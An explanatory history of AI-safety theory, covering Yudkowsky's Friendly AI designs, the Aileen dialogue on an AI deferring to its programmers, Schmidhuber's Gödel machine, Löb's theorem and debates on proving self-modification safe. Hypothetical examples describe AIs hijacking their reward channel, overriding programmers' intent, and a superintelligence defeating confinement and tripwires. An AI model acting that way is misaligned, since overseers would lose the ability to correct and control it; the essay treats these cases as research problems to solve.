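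Causal validity semantics applies the same approach to the AI's code. The programmers' intentions lead them to type, their typing produces code, and the code produces behaviour, but errors can occur at any stage. Someone who is typing "friendly" and sees "frq" on the screen deletes the "q" because they didn't intend it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to treat bugs in its code and bad principles in its design the same way. The AI would take a line of code only as evidence that some programmer had thought it was a good idea. Writing a craving for ice cream into the source code would have no more effect than typing a suggestion that the AI should have one. The AI would look for its programmers' mistakes and rewrite itself as they should have written it.

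### Aileen and the horrified programmers

In June 2002, an SL4 subscriber called Anand asked about the design, and Yudkowsky answered with a long example, an imaginary conversation between a programmer and an AI named Aileen about some disasters described in *Creating Friendly AI*. In one, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests that this is not what "love" meant, but the AI sees no reason to change its goal, since doing so would lead to fewer copies.

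Aileen's programmer points out that the people in these stories are horrified by what they have made, which usually means someone built the AI wrongly. Their horror is only a clue, because the programmers might instead be selfish people whose AI has grown altruistic and will not make them kings of the world. When Aileen asks how the two cases differ, the programmer answers that the selfish people would change their minds if they became more intelligent, while the people in the stories would still be horrified.

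The programmer adds that until Aileen is well beyond human intelligence, it should assume that horrified programmers are right, even if it cannot see how they could be. If Aileen defers and the programmers are wrong, someone can probably fix the mistake later, but if it refuses and they are right, the damage is permanent.

Aileen then objects that the AIs in the stories went wrong because the foundations of their reasoning were faulty. If Aileen's foundations are faulty too, they will override a rule of thumb about horror, and Aileen cannot give the rule enough weight without distorting its reasoning. The programmer first suggests that Aileen doubt everything a little, since the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with false memories. Aileen replies that general doubt gives it little reason to favour the programmers in particular. The programmer next argues that if Aileen has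 found a real mistake by the programmers, it will probably still be able to see the mistake after cooperating for a while. Aileen accepts this and adds that if the programmers start contradicting their own earlier advice on recognising mistakes just to win its agreement, they are probably the ones in error.

Yudkowsky wrote both parts, so Aileen's agreement is not evidence that a real AI would agree. He didn't say what an AI would have to compute to accept the argument, and an AI with foundations bad enough to need the rule may be unable to follow it. His answer was to give the AI many overlapping ways to recognise a mistake, and to have the programmers test copies of it until they failed, then teach the AI to avoid each failure.

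In the same message he tentatively called the design "structurally inescapable". He thought the AI should be able to recognise anything he could imagine going wrong as the error of a fallible programmer, but this reasoning did not cover errors he could not imagine.

### What the design left undefined

The AI corrects its programmers by asking what better versions of them would have done, which requires a standard for what counts as better. Yudkowsky hoped to find that standard in traits that all people share. Anand asked what evidence there was for shared moral traits. Yudkowsky cited work in evolutionary psychology, according to which complex adaptations are almost always common to a whole species. He did not name any of the moral traits, because he expected the AI to work them out.

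Yudkowsky also relied on a rule that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Under this rule, the AI should distrust a goal that came from a stray error. But the AI's good goals also have causes, which run back through the programmers and their evolution to the chemistry of the early Earth, which had no validity to pass on. An AI that applied the rule consistently would therefore distrust every goal, including the goals that gave it a reason to apply the rule. Yudkowsky admitted to being "slightly shaky" on this point. His provisional answer was to let the system as a whole judge each of its parts, including the rule. He thought people revise their own morals in much this way, but that does not show that an AI doing the same would ever stop revising its goals or end up with good ones.

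Yudkowsky also did not state the design in a form that anyone could prove things about. *Creating Friendly AI* contains little mathematics beyond the arithmetic of evidence, and one remark in it begins, "I usually distrust mathematics". Others found different gaps. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard, for example, complained that the analysis neglected politics, and Yudkowsky (2003) replied to him.

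### Yudkowsky's change of mind

By his own later account, Yudkowsky decided within months of the Aileen message that he was not ready to build an AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he recalls looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising what they would have done. A companion post, *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), traces this realisation to the idea of an optimization process, meaning anything that steers the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He had been comparing human intelligence with natural selection. While writing a science-fiction story, he invented a third example, a physical effect that forced a certain outcome without any thought, and saw what all three had in common. Such a process steers towards whatever its utility function scores highly, however worthless that is. He now thought his 1997 design would have turned everything within reach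 into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In 2001 he had recommended Friendly AI "just to be sure", without knowing whether a superintelligence could devote itself to something pointless. Now he concluded that he should stop, admit that he did not know how to build an AI safely, and wait until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

He wrote both posts about six years after the events, and warns that he is unsure of their order and even of the year. The posts criticise the 1997 proposals and do not work through the 2001 design. But *My Naturalistic Awakening* lists some ideas that seem sensible for an agent with goals and stop making sense for an optimization process. One is that an AI might realise its goals are not what its programmers meant to ask for. Causal validity semantics depends on an AI realising this. An optimizer could work out what its programmers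 had meant, but it would have no reason to act on it unless its goal already referred to their meaning.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important, and that somebody else would build a powerful AI first. Another reader answered that there was no point in building one sooner without knowing that the outcome would be good.

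### The three problems of 2004

In May 2004, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided Friendly AI into three problems:

1. Maintain a precisely specified invariant in a goal system that modifies itself.
2. Choose something nice for the AI to do.
3. Design a framework for an invariant that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity.

He thought the third problem was the hardest and the first the easiest, calling it "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint".

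In a conversation that a subscriber posted to SL4 that month, Yudkowsky outlined a solution. He proposed to state the invariant exactly, then build a process that provably obeys it. Obeying it would include building only successors that provably obey it too. The proof could cover only what the AI controls almost completely, such as its own transistors, because the effects of its actions on the outside world are uncertain.

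Such a proof would not make the AI's goal a good one. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it does this by making them happy. After many rewrites, it discovers that tiny smiley faces satisfy the goal equally well, and it covers the universe with them. The goal never changed, but the programmers had not understood what it meant.

He proposed that the AI's task should be to work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. For example, if Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, then in this sense Fred wants box B. The invariant could then refer to whatever is in people's minds, so nobody would have to write out human values exactly.

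Yudkowsky also listed four ways of wiping out humanity that he considered easier than building a Friendly AI:

- Try designs until a few things work, and join them into an AI that improves itself, without necessarily understanding why they work.
- Build a system that modifies itself by probabilistic methods and has no fixed target, for example by directed evolution.
- Use deduction to preserve an invariant, but misjudge what the invariant will make the AI do.
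- Wait for faster computers, which let people with less understanding succeed by brute force.

Only the deductive route involves a rigorous basis for self-modification, so by this time Yudkowsky had given up the claim that people needed such a theory to build a powerful AI, though he thought they needed one to survive it. In 2001 he had called directed evolution an ineffective way to build AI, while conceding that enough computing power might make it work, but now he listed it among the easy routes to disaster.

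Yudkowsky did not explain why preserving an invariant should be relatively straightforward, and he soon had reason to doubt that it was. That October he was discussing a difficulty with having an AI prove things about its own reasoning. In January 2005, his *Technical definitions of FAI* listed four remaining problems, two of which were specifying a provable invariant and building an AI that could prove it would obey one.

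## 2003–2011: The Gödel machine and the dispute over Löb's theorem

In May 2004, Yudkowsky outlined a process that would build only successors that provably obey an invariant. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, had already described a similar design in *Gödel Machines* (2003). His program can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The name "Gödel machine" honours the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

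Schmidhuber was mainly interested in capability. Most learning programs could improve their behaviour but not their learning procedures, so people had to invent better ones and prove that they worked. He wanted a machine to take over all this work, including the proofs.

### How the machine works

A Gödel machine runs for a limited number of time steps and can receive a reward at each one. Its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then on:

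u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E is the expected value. Schmidhuber also allows any other formally specified utility function.

Two programs share the computer. The solver deals with the outside world and can be any existing method, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for new code and a proof that the new code would do better. If the solver is the timetable program from the first section, it keeps drawing up timetables while the proof searcher runs.

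The searcher works from axioms in the machine's memory, which describe:

- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the memory;
- the costs of instructions and actions, and the inputs that count as rewards;
- whatever the designers know about the environment, which may be only a range of possible probability distributions;
- the machine's own initial code;
- the utility function;
- ordinary arithmetic and probability theory.

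A program can hold a complete description of itself without an infinite regress, since some programs print their own code.

A rewrite then happens as follows:

1. The searcher runs a short program that writes some new code, called switchprog, and builds a proof line by line. It can add a line only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording part of the machine's current memory as a fact. This keeps invalid lines out of the proof.
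2. The machine compares the last line of the proof with a fixed pattern, the target theorem. The pattern involves a single bit of memory, the switchbit, which is normally 0: u(state at time t₁ with switchbit 1) > u(state at time t₁ with switchbit 0).
3. If the line fits the pattern and there is enough time left before t₁, the machine sets the switchbit to 1.
4. Once t₁ has passed, the machine hands control to switchprog, which may overwrite the solver, the searcher, the axioms and even the utility function.

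The searcher doesn't have to calculate either utility, only prove which is higher. It always compares them using the current utility function, even if the rewrite would change that function. Schmidhuber gives this as the reason the machine wouldn't switch to a bogus goal that promises huge rewards. If the axioms are true, the design meets a version of the stability claim, but that doesn't make the goal a good one. Schmidhuber notes that where endlessly repeating one pleasurable action earns the most reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

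The searcher cannot run its short programs one after another, because some never stop. Schmidhuber gives each program a probability P, lower for longer programs, and the searcher runs them in phases. In phase i, every program whose P is at least 1/2ⁱ runs for 2ⁱ × P steps. In phase 10, for example, a program with P = 1/2 runs for 512 steps and one with P = 1/8 runs for 128.

If some program would find a proof in k steps, this search finds it in roughly k/P steps. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in order of complexity, because the factor 1/P does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. But in a language with 16 instructions, a program 100 instructions long has a P of 1/16¹⁰⁰, so the search takes more than 10¹²⁰ times as long as running that program. Schmidhuber hoped the machine would remove such delays by rewriting its own searcher, but it would have to find the first proof at the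 original speed.

### The global optimality theorem

A program that installs the first improvement it finds may miss a better one. Schmidhuber proved that a Gödel machine with consistent axioms avoids this mistake. His global optimality theorem states that whenever the machine installs a rewrite, doing so has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. This follows because leaving the switchbit at 0 means continuing the search, so the utility of leaving it there already reflects every rewrite the searcher would find later.

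Suppose the timetable machine has 100 days left to run. Rewrite A would save 50 hours of delay a day, rewrite B would save 80, and each would delete the searcher. If the searcher would find B tomorrow, installing A today saves 50 × 100 = 5,000 hours, while waiting for B saves 80 × 99 = 7,920. The target theorem for A is then false, so the machine cannot prove it from true axioms. If B would take 60 days to find, waiting saves only 80 × 40 = 3,200 hours, and the machine would do better to install A.

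The same reasoning covers damage from later rewrites, because the utility of installing a rewrite depends on everything the new code will do, including how it rewrites itself. A proof that the first rewrite is worthwhile therefore accounts for the later ones.

The theorem calls a rewrite "optimal" only relative to what this particular searcher would otherwise find, which may be far from the best possible program. The guarantee also requires the axioms to be true, because consistent axioms can still describe the environment incorrectly.

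Schmidhuber admits several limits. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore improvements whose usefulness it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing power. One can also construct environments where it never proves a target theorem. A real machine would also miss any improvement whose proof needed too much time or memory. Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, adds Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can decide a non-trivial question about what arbitrary programs compute. He had earlier argued that this matters little to a machine that will only face a limited number of events.

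These limits did not worry Schmidhuber, because if nobody can prove that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either." This is a weak defence, since people often improve programs by testing them, without proving anything. Schmidhuber had done this with an earlier method, the success-story algorithm, which let a program modify itself and periodically undid any changes that had not been followed by faster reward. Programs using it had solved a complex task, while the Gödel machine, which he considered theoretically much more powerful, was still a design on paper. The design showed how a rigorous basis for self-modification might work in principle, but it gave no reason to think that capable AI needed one.

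### Löb's theorem

The global optimality theorem applies once the machine has proved a target theorem, but it does not establish which target theorems the machine can prove. Löb's theorem makes it especially difficult to prove one for a rewrite that affects how the machine handles proofs.

□P means "this formal system has a proof of P". Ideally, a system could prove □P → P ("if P has a proof, then P") for every statement P, which would amount to proving its own soundness. But by Löb's theorem, it can prove □P → P only if it can also prove P itself.

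The proof resembles a paradox about Santa Claus. Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists." Suppose it is true. Then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This shows that if the sentence is true, Santa Claus exists. That is the sentence itself, so it is true, and Santa Claus exists.

Formal systems escape this paradox because a consistent one cannot define truth for its own statements. It can define provability, however, since checking a proof is a mechanical task. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable" and uses three facts about any system strong enough to describe its own proofs:

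- Checking: if the system proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check the proof.
- Joining: the system proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q), because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P together give a proof of Q.
- Self-checking: the system proves □P → □□P, which is the checking rule stated within the system.

Gödel's method also provides a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then C". Now suppose the system proves □C → C. It then proves each of these lines:

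1. L ↔ (□L → C), by Gödel's method.
2. □(L → (□L → C)), by checking, from the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □L → □(□L → C), by joining, from line 2.
4. □L → (□□L → □C), by joining again, from line 3.
5. □L → □□L, by self-checking.
6. □L → □C, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □C → C, by our supposition.
8. □L → C, from lines 6 and 7.
9. L, because line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1.
10. □L, by checking, from line 9.
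11. C, from lines 8 and 10.

Suppose C is the statement 0 = 1. Ordinary arithmetic disproves C, so □C → C amounts to the statement that 0 = 1 has no proof, which means the system is consistent. If the system proves that, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, stated in the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* as the result that no sufficiently strong mathematical theory can prove its own consistency. The small system for addition in the first section is too weak to describe its own proofs, but arithmetic with multiplication is strong enough.

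Löb's theorem is easy to misread, and *The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem*, which Yudkowsky drew with Marcello Herreshoff, ends with a puzzle based on one misreading. If the theorem meant that (□C → C) → C holds for every C, then every unprovable statement would be true, including 2 = 1. When C has no proof, □C is false, so □C → C is automatically true, and C follows.

In the proof above, the mistake would occur at line 10. The checking rule applies only to statements that the system has proved. If □C → C is only an assumption, then L in line 9 depends on that assumption, and the system has no proof of L to check. For a sound system, □C → C is true for every C, but the system can prove it only when it can prove C.

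### Replacing the proof verifier

Suppose a Gödel machine considers installing a faster proof verifier that uses the same formal system. As the first section explained, the old version has to trust the new version's proofs in advance. The obvious way to justify that trust is to prove that whatever the new verifier accepts is true (□P → P for every P, including 0 = 1), but a consistent system cannot prove this.

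The machine can check a proof it already has and accept the conclusion. The difficulty is approving all the proofs that the new version might find later.

A machine can get round this by giving its successor a weaker formal system. Let Theory-0 be some formal system, and let Theory-1 be the same system plus an axiom that Theory-0 is consistent. A machine using Theory-1 can prove that Theory-0 is consistent, so it could approve a successor that uses Theory-0. But Yudkowsky pointed out in October 2004 that the successor could not approve any further rewrites.

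### "A difficulty with AI reflectivity"

Yudkowsky made that point in an SL4 thread called "A difficulty with AI reflectivity". He had started the thread by arguing that a Gödel machine cannot switch to a new verifier unless it proves that if that verifier accepts a statement P, then P.

Goertzel thought the machine didn't need to prove this much. He suggested proving only that whenever the new verifier accepts P, either P is true or the old verifier would have accepted it too. Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, gave a simpler version. He wrote that the point of a new theorem prover is to find proofs faster, so the machine only has to show that the new prover will prove exactly the same theorems as the current one.

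Löb's theorem does not prevent such a proof. The machine has to show that two programs give the same answers, as in the first section, where a routine that returned n replaced one that computed 0 + n. It can show this without establishing whether the answers are true.

Yudkowsky replied that Schmidhuber's machine must prove that a rewrite raises expected utility, and that doing the same thing faster may not raise it. He imagined a solver that keeps pressing a button that gives it the equivalent of a nasty electric shock. If each shock lowers its utility by 10 points and it presses the button once a minute, doubling its speed raises the loss from 10 points a minute to 20.

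A faster verifier raises the same problem. It lets the machine make more rewrites in the same time, but this helps only if the rewrites are good, and the machine's reason to expect good rewrites is that the verifier accepts only true theorems. Goertzel and Dai had found a way to show that a new verifier is at least as reliable as the old one, but they had not shown that a Gödel machine could prove, under its own rule, that installing the new one is an improvement.

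Yudkowsky then sketched a repair that used a different test for each part of the machine:

- To rewrite anything except the verifier, the machine would prove that the change raises expected utility, on the assumption that the verifier accepts only correct theorems about the world. He was not sure that this assumption was allowable.
- To rewrite the verifier, the machine would prove that the new one accepts only proofs that the old one would accept. Utility would not come into it.

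With this split, some of the code, such as the connection between the verifier and the rest of the machine, would have to stay fixed, so the machine could no longer rewrite everything. The old formal system would also need to contain a full copy of itself, which required mathematics he had not seen anywhere. He warned that he had not formalised the argument and that it might contain "some catastrophic flaw".

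The second test is also too easy to pass. A verifier that rejects every proof would pass, because it accepts nothing the old one would reject, so the machine could install it and never change again. Dai's "if and only if" rules this case out, but neither condition lets the machine determine when one acceptable verifier is better than another. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty himself.

Even a working repair would not have satisfied him. He had used the Gödel machine only to illustrate a deeper problem, and wanted an AI that could weigh different kinds of mathematics, such as classical and intuitionistic. Intuitionists do not accept that something exists merely because its non-existence would lead to a contradiction. An AI limited to what its first verifier accepted could never adopt a stronger system, however good its reasons.

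### Choosing the axioms

Dai did not think the machine had to be split. He proposed building the utility function into the axioms and choosing them so that the machine could prove a new verifier useful only by proving that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one, but faster. He conceded that such a machine would miss many improvements. It also could not fix any mistakes in its axioms, such as a carelessly defined utility function, and Dai did not see how anyone could safely define a utility function for a general AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell".

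Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do what Dai wanted. He could imagine proving that a shortcut always gives the same result as the full calculation, as with alpha-beta search, which game-playing programs use to skip lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. But proving that an unreliable shortcut will probably raise utility seemed to him a new kind of problem. A theorem prover that judges rewrites of itself would raise further problems, probably including Gödel's. He knew of no formal system for expected utility that covered any of this.

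Schmidhuber addresses part of this objection in the 2006 version of his paper. He sees no basic difficulty in adding the standard axioms of probability, and notes that the literature contains many proofs about how learning methods behave in uncertain environments. Those proofs show that people can reason formally about expected results. But they usually cover a fixed method, while a Gödel machine has to reason about a program whose future behaviour depends on what it proves. The paper does not mention Löb's theorem.

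Dai could have added an axiom that an equivalent but faster verifier always raises utility. The machine would then accept the new verifier, but only because its designers had assumed that the system works. If more speed does harm, as in the example of the shocks, the axiom would be false and might contradict the axioms that define utility. Dai's proposal therefore gets the rewrite approved without supplying the justification Yudkowsky wanted.

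### Doubt, outside help and contradiction

Other subscribers questioned whether an AI needed such proofs at all. Michael Roy Ames told Yudkowsky that people do not "go 'up in flames'" over these paradoxes, because they accept a reasonable amount of doubt. He said a designer could let an AI accept a very small level of doubt too. Ames thought the Santa Claus paradox was a problem only for toy systems, since a system connected to the real world can check its conclusions there. He argued that an AI should test changes to itself this way even after proving them correct from its axioms.

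This is a good answer to the capability claim, because a program that accepts a well-tested verifier does not need a proof that the verifier is sound. But Ames did not show that an AI's goals would survive a long series of slightly doubtful rewrites, which was Yudkowsky's main concern.

Paul Fidika, another subscriber, answered Yudkowsky with an argument about the size of programs. A string of bits is random, in the sense he used, if no program shorter than the string can print it. If an AI's code and instructions together take up one million bits, it cannot print the first random string of two million bits when asked. Any string it printed would be the output of a program of about one million bits, and so would not be random. Rewriting its own code would not help. Fidika concluded that a seed AI must depend on its environment to identify some improvements, and that waiting for this feedback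 would rule out a very sudden rise in intelligence.

Fidika pointed out that the argument applies to every computable intelligence, including people. It shows that no program can solve certain artificial problems, but not that an AI would run out of useful improvements or could find them only slowly.

Goertzel saw missed improvements as a general weakness of AI based on theorem proving. He suggested that an inconsistent or paraconsistent AI would not have this weakness, because chance or contact with the outside world could lead it to states of mind that nobody could predict from its axioms. In a paraconsistent system, a contradiction does not make every statement provable. Goertzel acknowledged that the unpredictability of such AIs brought obvious risks.

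Yudkowsky agreed that an AI should be paraconsistent, for safety. He wrote that people already reason this way, since supposing that 2 + 2 = 5 does not seem to imply that Gertrude Stein is Queen of England. But he thought an actual contradiction in an AI's beliefs would always be a sign of a mistake. An inconsistent system can prove more than a consistent one, but this helps only if what it proves tends to be true or useful.

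Paraconsistency alone would not avoid Löb's theorem either. The eleven-line proof above uses only ordinary reasoning with "if" and the three facts about provability, not the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. A paraconsistent system that keeps all of these and adds □C → C as an axiom for every C can still prove every statement.

### The discussion in 2011

Yudkowsky spoke about the problem again at the 2011 Singularity Summit. In November of that year, LessWrong readers went back to the 2004 thread, and several thought Dai had already solved the problem.

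One reader objected that Dai's answer would let the machine copy its theorem prover, but not the rule it uses to make decisions. Suppose the machine assumes that its formal system is consistent and acts on whatever it can prove using this assumption. It may then be able to approve a copy of its prover. But the new version would also have to act on proofs that use the assumption, and the old version would have to show that this is safe. Using an assumption in every proof is equivalent to adding it to the system as an axiom. Löb's theorem applies to the enlarged system as well, so the machine faces the same problem again. Dai's answer is therefore incomplete, although he was right that the machine can prove two verifiers equivalent.

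Another reader asked why consistency should matter when the machine only has to compare expected utilities, which might take a huge amount of computation but did not seem logically impossible. The reply was that the machine would have to predict its own actions, and that the simplest ways of doing so never finish, because each prediction requires another. A Gödel machine also assigns probabilities only to states of its environment, so it cannot treat a mathematical statement, such as the consistency of its own axioms, as 99% likely.

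A third suggestion relied on the fact that a system can verify any particular proof. For each proof t and statement P, it can prove "if t is a proof of P, then P". Löb's theorem does not forbid this. But the machine has to approve its successor before the successor's proofs are available to check, so it needs one proof that covers all of them.

Readers also asked whether a Gödel machine would ever rewrite itself even once. In simple cases it would. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment in which the machine earns the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should stop what it is doing and start pressing the lever. The machine then switches directly to the best strategy and has no reason to improve its verifier.

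The global optimality theorem complicates the harder cases, because the machine can install a rewrite only after proving that doing so is better than waiting for anything else its searcher might find. If the best strategy is uncomputable, or if the axioms are too weak to prove that a strategy is good enough, the search might go on forever. Nobody in the discussion could settle the question, and Löb's theorem appeared to be only one of several possible obstacles.

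One participant proposed a simpler machine made of two programs, a solver and a searcher. The searcher would never change itself, but would replace the solver whenever it proved that another solver was better. If self-modification turned out to be useful, the searcher could install a solver that modified itself. This machine could find many easy improvements without running into the problem posed by Löb's theorem. The participant conceded that the design treats both programs as if they existed outside the world they act on, so the solver might accidentally destroy the hardware that runs the searcher. To prevent that, the searcher would have to reason about what the solver could do to it, which might bring that problem back.

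A longer LessWrong post that December explained why it is hard for a machine to approve even a faster proof searcher. Call the current machine M and the faster one M′. In the same time, M′ can consider rewrites that M would never reach. To show that M′ is better, M has to show that any extra rewrites M′ accepts will be good. M′ accepts a rewrite when it finds a proof that the rewrite is good, so M has to prove that if such a proof exists, the rewrite is good. By a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, M can prove this only if it can already prove that the rewrite is good. In that case, M could install the rewrite without M′.

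The December argument casts doubt on one of Schmidhuber's examples. He had written that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. If the argument is right, the machine can prove that the new searcher is faster, but not that faster searching is better. There is an exception if the machine can prove that its solver does better with more time, because it can then speed up its code and commit the time saved to the solver.

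The argument was informal, because the writer had found a full version difficult and unenlightening. Most people expect a Gödel machine to improve itself because they think better search leads to better rewrites. The argument shows that the machine may be unable to use this reasoning, though it does not prove that the machine will never improve itself. The writer also considered letting the machine use strong beliefs instead of proofs, much as Ames had suggested, but thought this would change the problem without removing it. An agent should not believe that its confidence is accurate on every question, so someone would have to work out how far it can safely rely on its own beliefs.

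### Later formal work

Fallenstein and Soares (2014) gave a partial answer about the first rewrite in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*. They studied agents very similar to Gödel machines, which approve a change to themselves only if they can prove that it is, in a certain sense, safe. They expected an advanced AI to modify itself often while leaving most of its structure alone, and they proved that, under certain assumptions about the outside world, their agent can justify such minor changes. In the process, they ran into the same difficulty with Löb's theorem, by then known as the Löbian obstacle. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) had described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a paper on agents that build successors like themselves.

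Schmidhuber later worked on a version that does not need the proof. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues study programs that write software and edit their own code. They found that the programs that scored best on coding tests did not always have the most potential for further improvement, so they judge a program by how well its descendants do, much as the utility of a rewrite in the original design includes all the rewrites that follow. They prove that knowing this quantity exactly would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, provided that only the final program's score matters and that tests can be repeated. Their working system has to estimate it from the test results of the descendants produced so far.

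## 2003–2012: Must each change be proved safe?

Yudkowsky kept asking for proof that each change was safe even after he found that a Gödel machine might be unable to approve its own new verifier. He thought an AI's goals would not survive a long series of rewrites without such proofs. His critics answered that nobody could produce them, that other safeguards mattered more, or that trusting a proof would itself be dangerous. They argued mainly about whether goals would stay stable without proofs, although some also thought that insisting on proof would rule out any practical AI.

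### The 2005 definition

In *Technical definitions of FAI* (Friendly AI), Yudkowsky defined Friendliness as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". He wanted the builders to have a model of their AI that assigned almost all the probability to Friendly outcomes, given the AI's starting code and data, and chips that worked as their designer promised. They would write this model out and ask the AI to check its own code against it.

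He allowed for hardware errors. A chip occasionally turns a 0 into a 1, so he wanted the designers to include such errors in their calculations and make sure that no single one could destroy the system. His example was Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, which calculates a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴ for a tiny mechanical logic unit, even though the atoms in it move partly at random.

A correct proof can still be useless if it concerns the wrong property. Yudkowsky illustrated this with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a reward-seeking agent with unlimited computing power. In his example, a practical version of AIXI provably keeps the invariant "maximise the reward channel", and people reward it by pressing a button. After some rewriting, the AI might make "reward channel" refer to a counter in its own memory, which it can raise at any time. The counter still fits the formal definition,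 so the theorem holds. Even if the AI kept maximising the original channel, it would do whatever kept the reward high, without regard for human lives.

Yudkowsky therefore divided the work into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants precisely enough that someone can prove a self-improving AI stays within one.
2. Design an AI that proves it will follow a given invariant.
3. Find a formal method for translating a human intention into an invariant.
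4. Intend something good.

He allowed a proof about the AI's design to rest on an unproved assumption, such as the consistency of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. He returned to causal validity semantics for the translation, in which the AI looks for its programmers' mistakes, and also required formal verification. He hoped for near certainty about the transistors but only "say, 90% probability" that the invariant matched the intention, and he was still working out how to get even that.

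Yudkowsky (2006) used chip design as a model for safe self-modification in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so engineers prove parts of the design correct. People make too many mistakes to check a proof of ten billion steps, and there are too many possible steps for theorem-proving programs to search alone. The engineers therefore choose the intermediate results, a complex program finds the steps between them, and a simple verifier checks every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might be able both to invent large designs and to verify them reliably, and so keep its goals stable through many rewrites.

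The comparison fits the second problem well but the third poorly. Chip engineers start with an exact definition of multiplication, but nobody had an exact definition of what is good for people.

### How small risks add up

*Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post about the Singularity Institute, argued that a proof of Friendliness might be wrong and that partial safety measures were worth having. Yudkowsky replied that he was not asking for perfect safety. He wanted proof mainly to avoid a separate chance of failure each time the AI rewrote itself, because over a billion rewrites those chances would add up to near-certain failure.

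Suppose each rewrite has the same independent chance, p, of ruining the AI's goals, so that surviving one does not change the risk of the next. The AI gets through n rewrites with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of ruin is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Chance of ruin per rewrite | After 1,000 rewrites | After 1 million | After 1 billion |
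|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

To keep the total chance of failure below 1% over a billion rewrites, the chance per rewrite must be below about 1 in 100 billion. Tests alone can hardly establish such a low figure. Even to be 95% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million representative trials without a failure. Each rewrite also produces a new program to test, and earlier trials are evidence about it only to the extent that it resembles the old one.

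Computer chips are highly predictable, so Yudkowsky thought that proof could remove the separate risk at each rewrite. The remaining risks would be shared by all the rewrites, such as a false axiom or a bug in the verifier. If there is a 1% chance that the verifier has a fatal bug, and nothing else can go wrong, the chance of ruin is at most 1% even after a billion rewrites.

But the risks of successive rewrites can also depend on each other when nobody proves anything. Suppose the first rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the AI's goals, and each successful rewrite makes the AI a better judge of the next one, halving the risk. The chances are then 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on, and their total never exceeds 0.2%, however many rewrites the AI makes. If each rewrite instead slightly damages the AI's judgment, doubling the risk, the chance that its goals are ruined reaches 72% after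 ten rewrites.

The arithmetic therefore shows that, for an AI to keep its goals, the risk must either start extremely low or fall quickly. It does not show that this requires proofs. An AI that checked its work with ever better tests might manage it, but nobody had built a seed AI, so nobody could say whether its risks would shrink or grow.

Proof also does not reduce the risk of choosing the wrong property. If there is a 10% chance that the invariant does not match what its makers intended, no number of correct proofs will lower that chance. The proofs may even make matters worse by protecting the mistaken goal through every rewrite.

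Readers of Yudkowsky's reply also argued about whether safeguards would fail independently. Some wanted several layers of protection, such as confining the AI and installing tripwires that would shut it down if it did something suspicious. If three independent layers each miss 10% of failures, together they miss only 0.1%. Others objected that an AI much more intelligent than its makers might find one weakness that let it defeat every layer. Yudkowsky accepted tripwires as a fallback that could warn people to abandon a design. But a tripwire in the AI's own code lasts only while the AI has a reason to keep it, and he considered it a hard open problem to write a utility function that gives the AI such a reason.

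### Would an AI protect its goals anyway?

Many people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint on it. In the 2006 draft, he replied that an AI could be able to change a goal without having a reason to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently wants people not to die. An AI that judges changes by its present goals likewise has a reason to refuse changes that conflict with them. He then asked what would happen if the AI changed its goals by mistake, and this question led him to chip verification.

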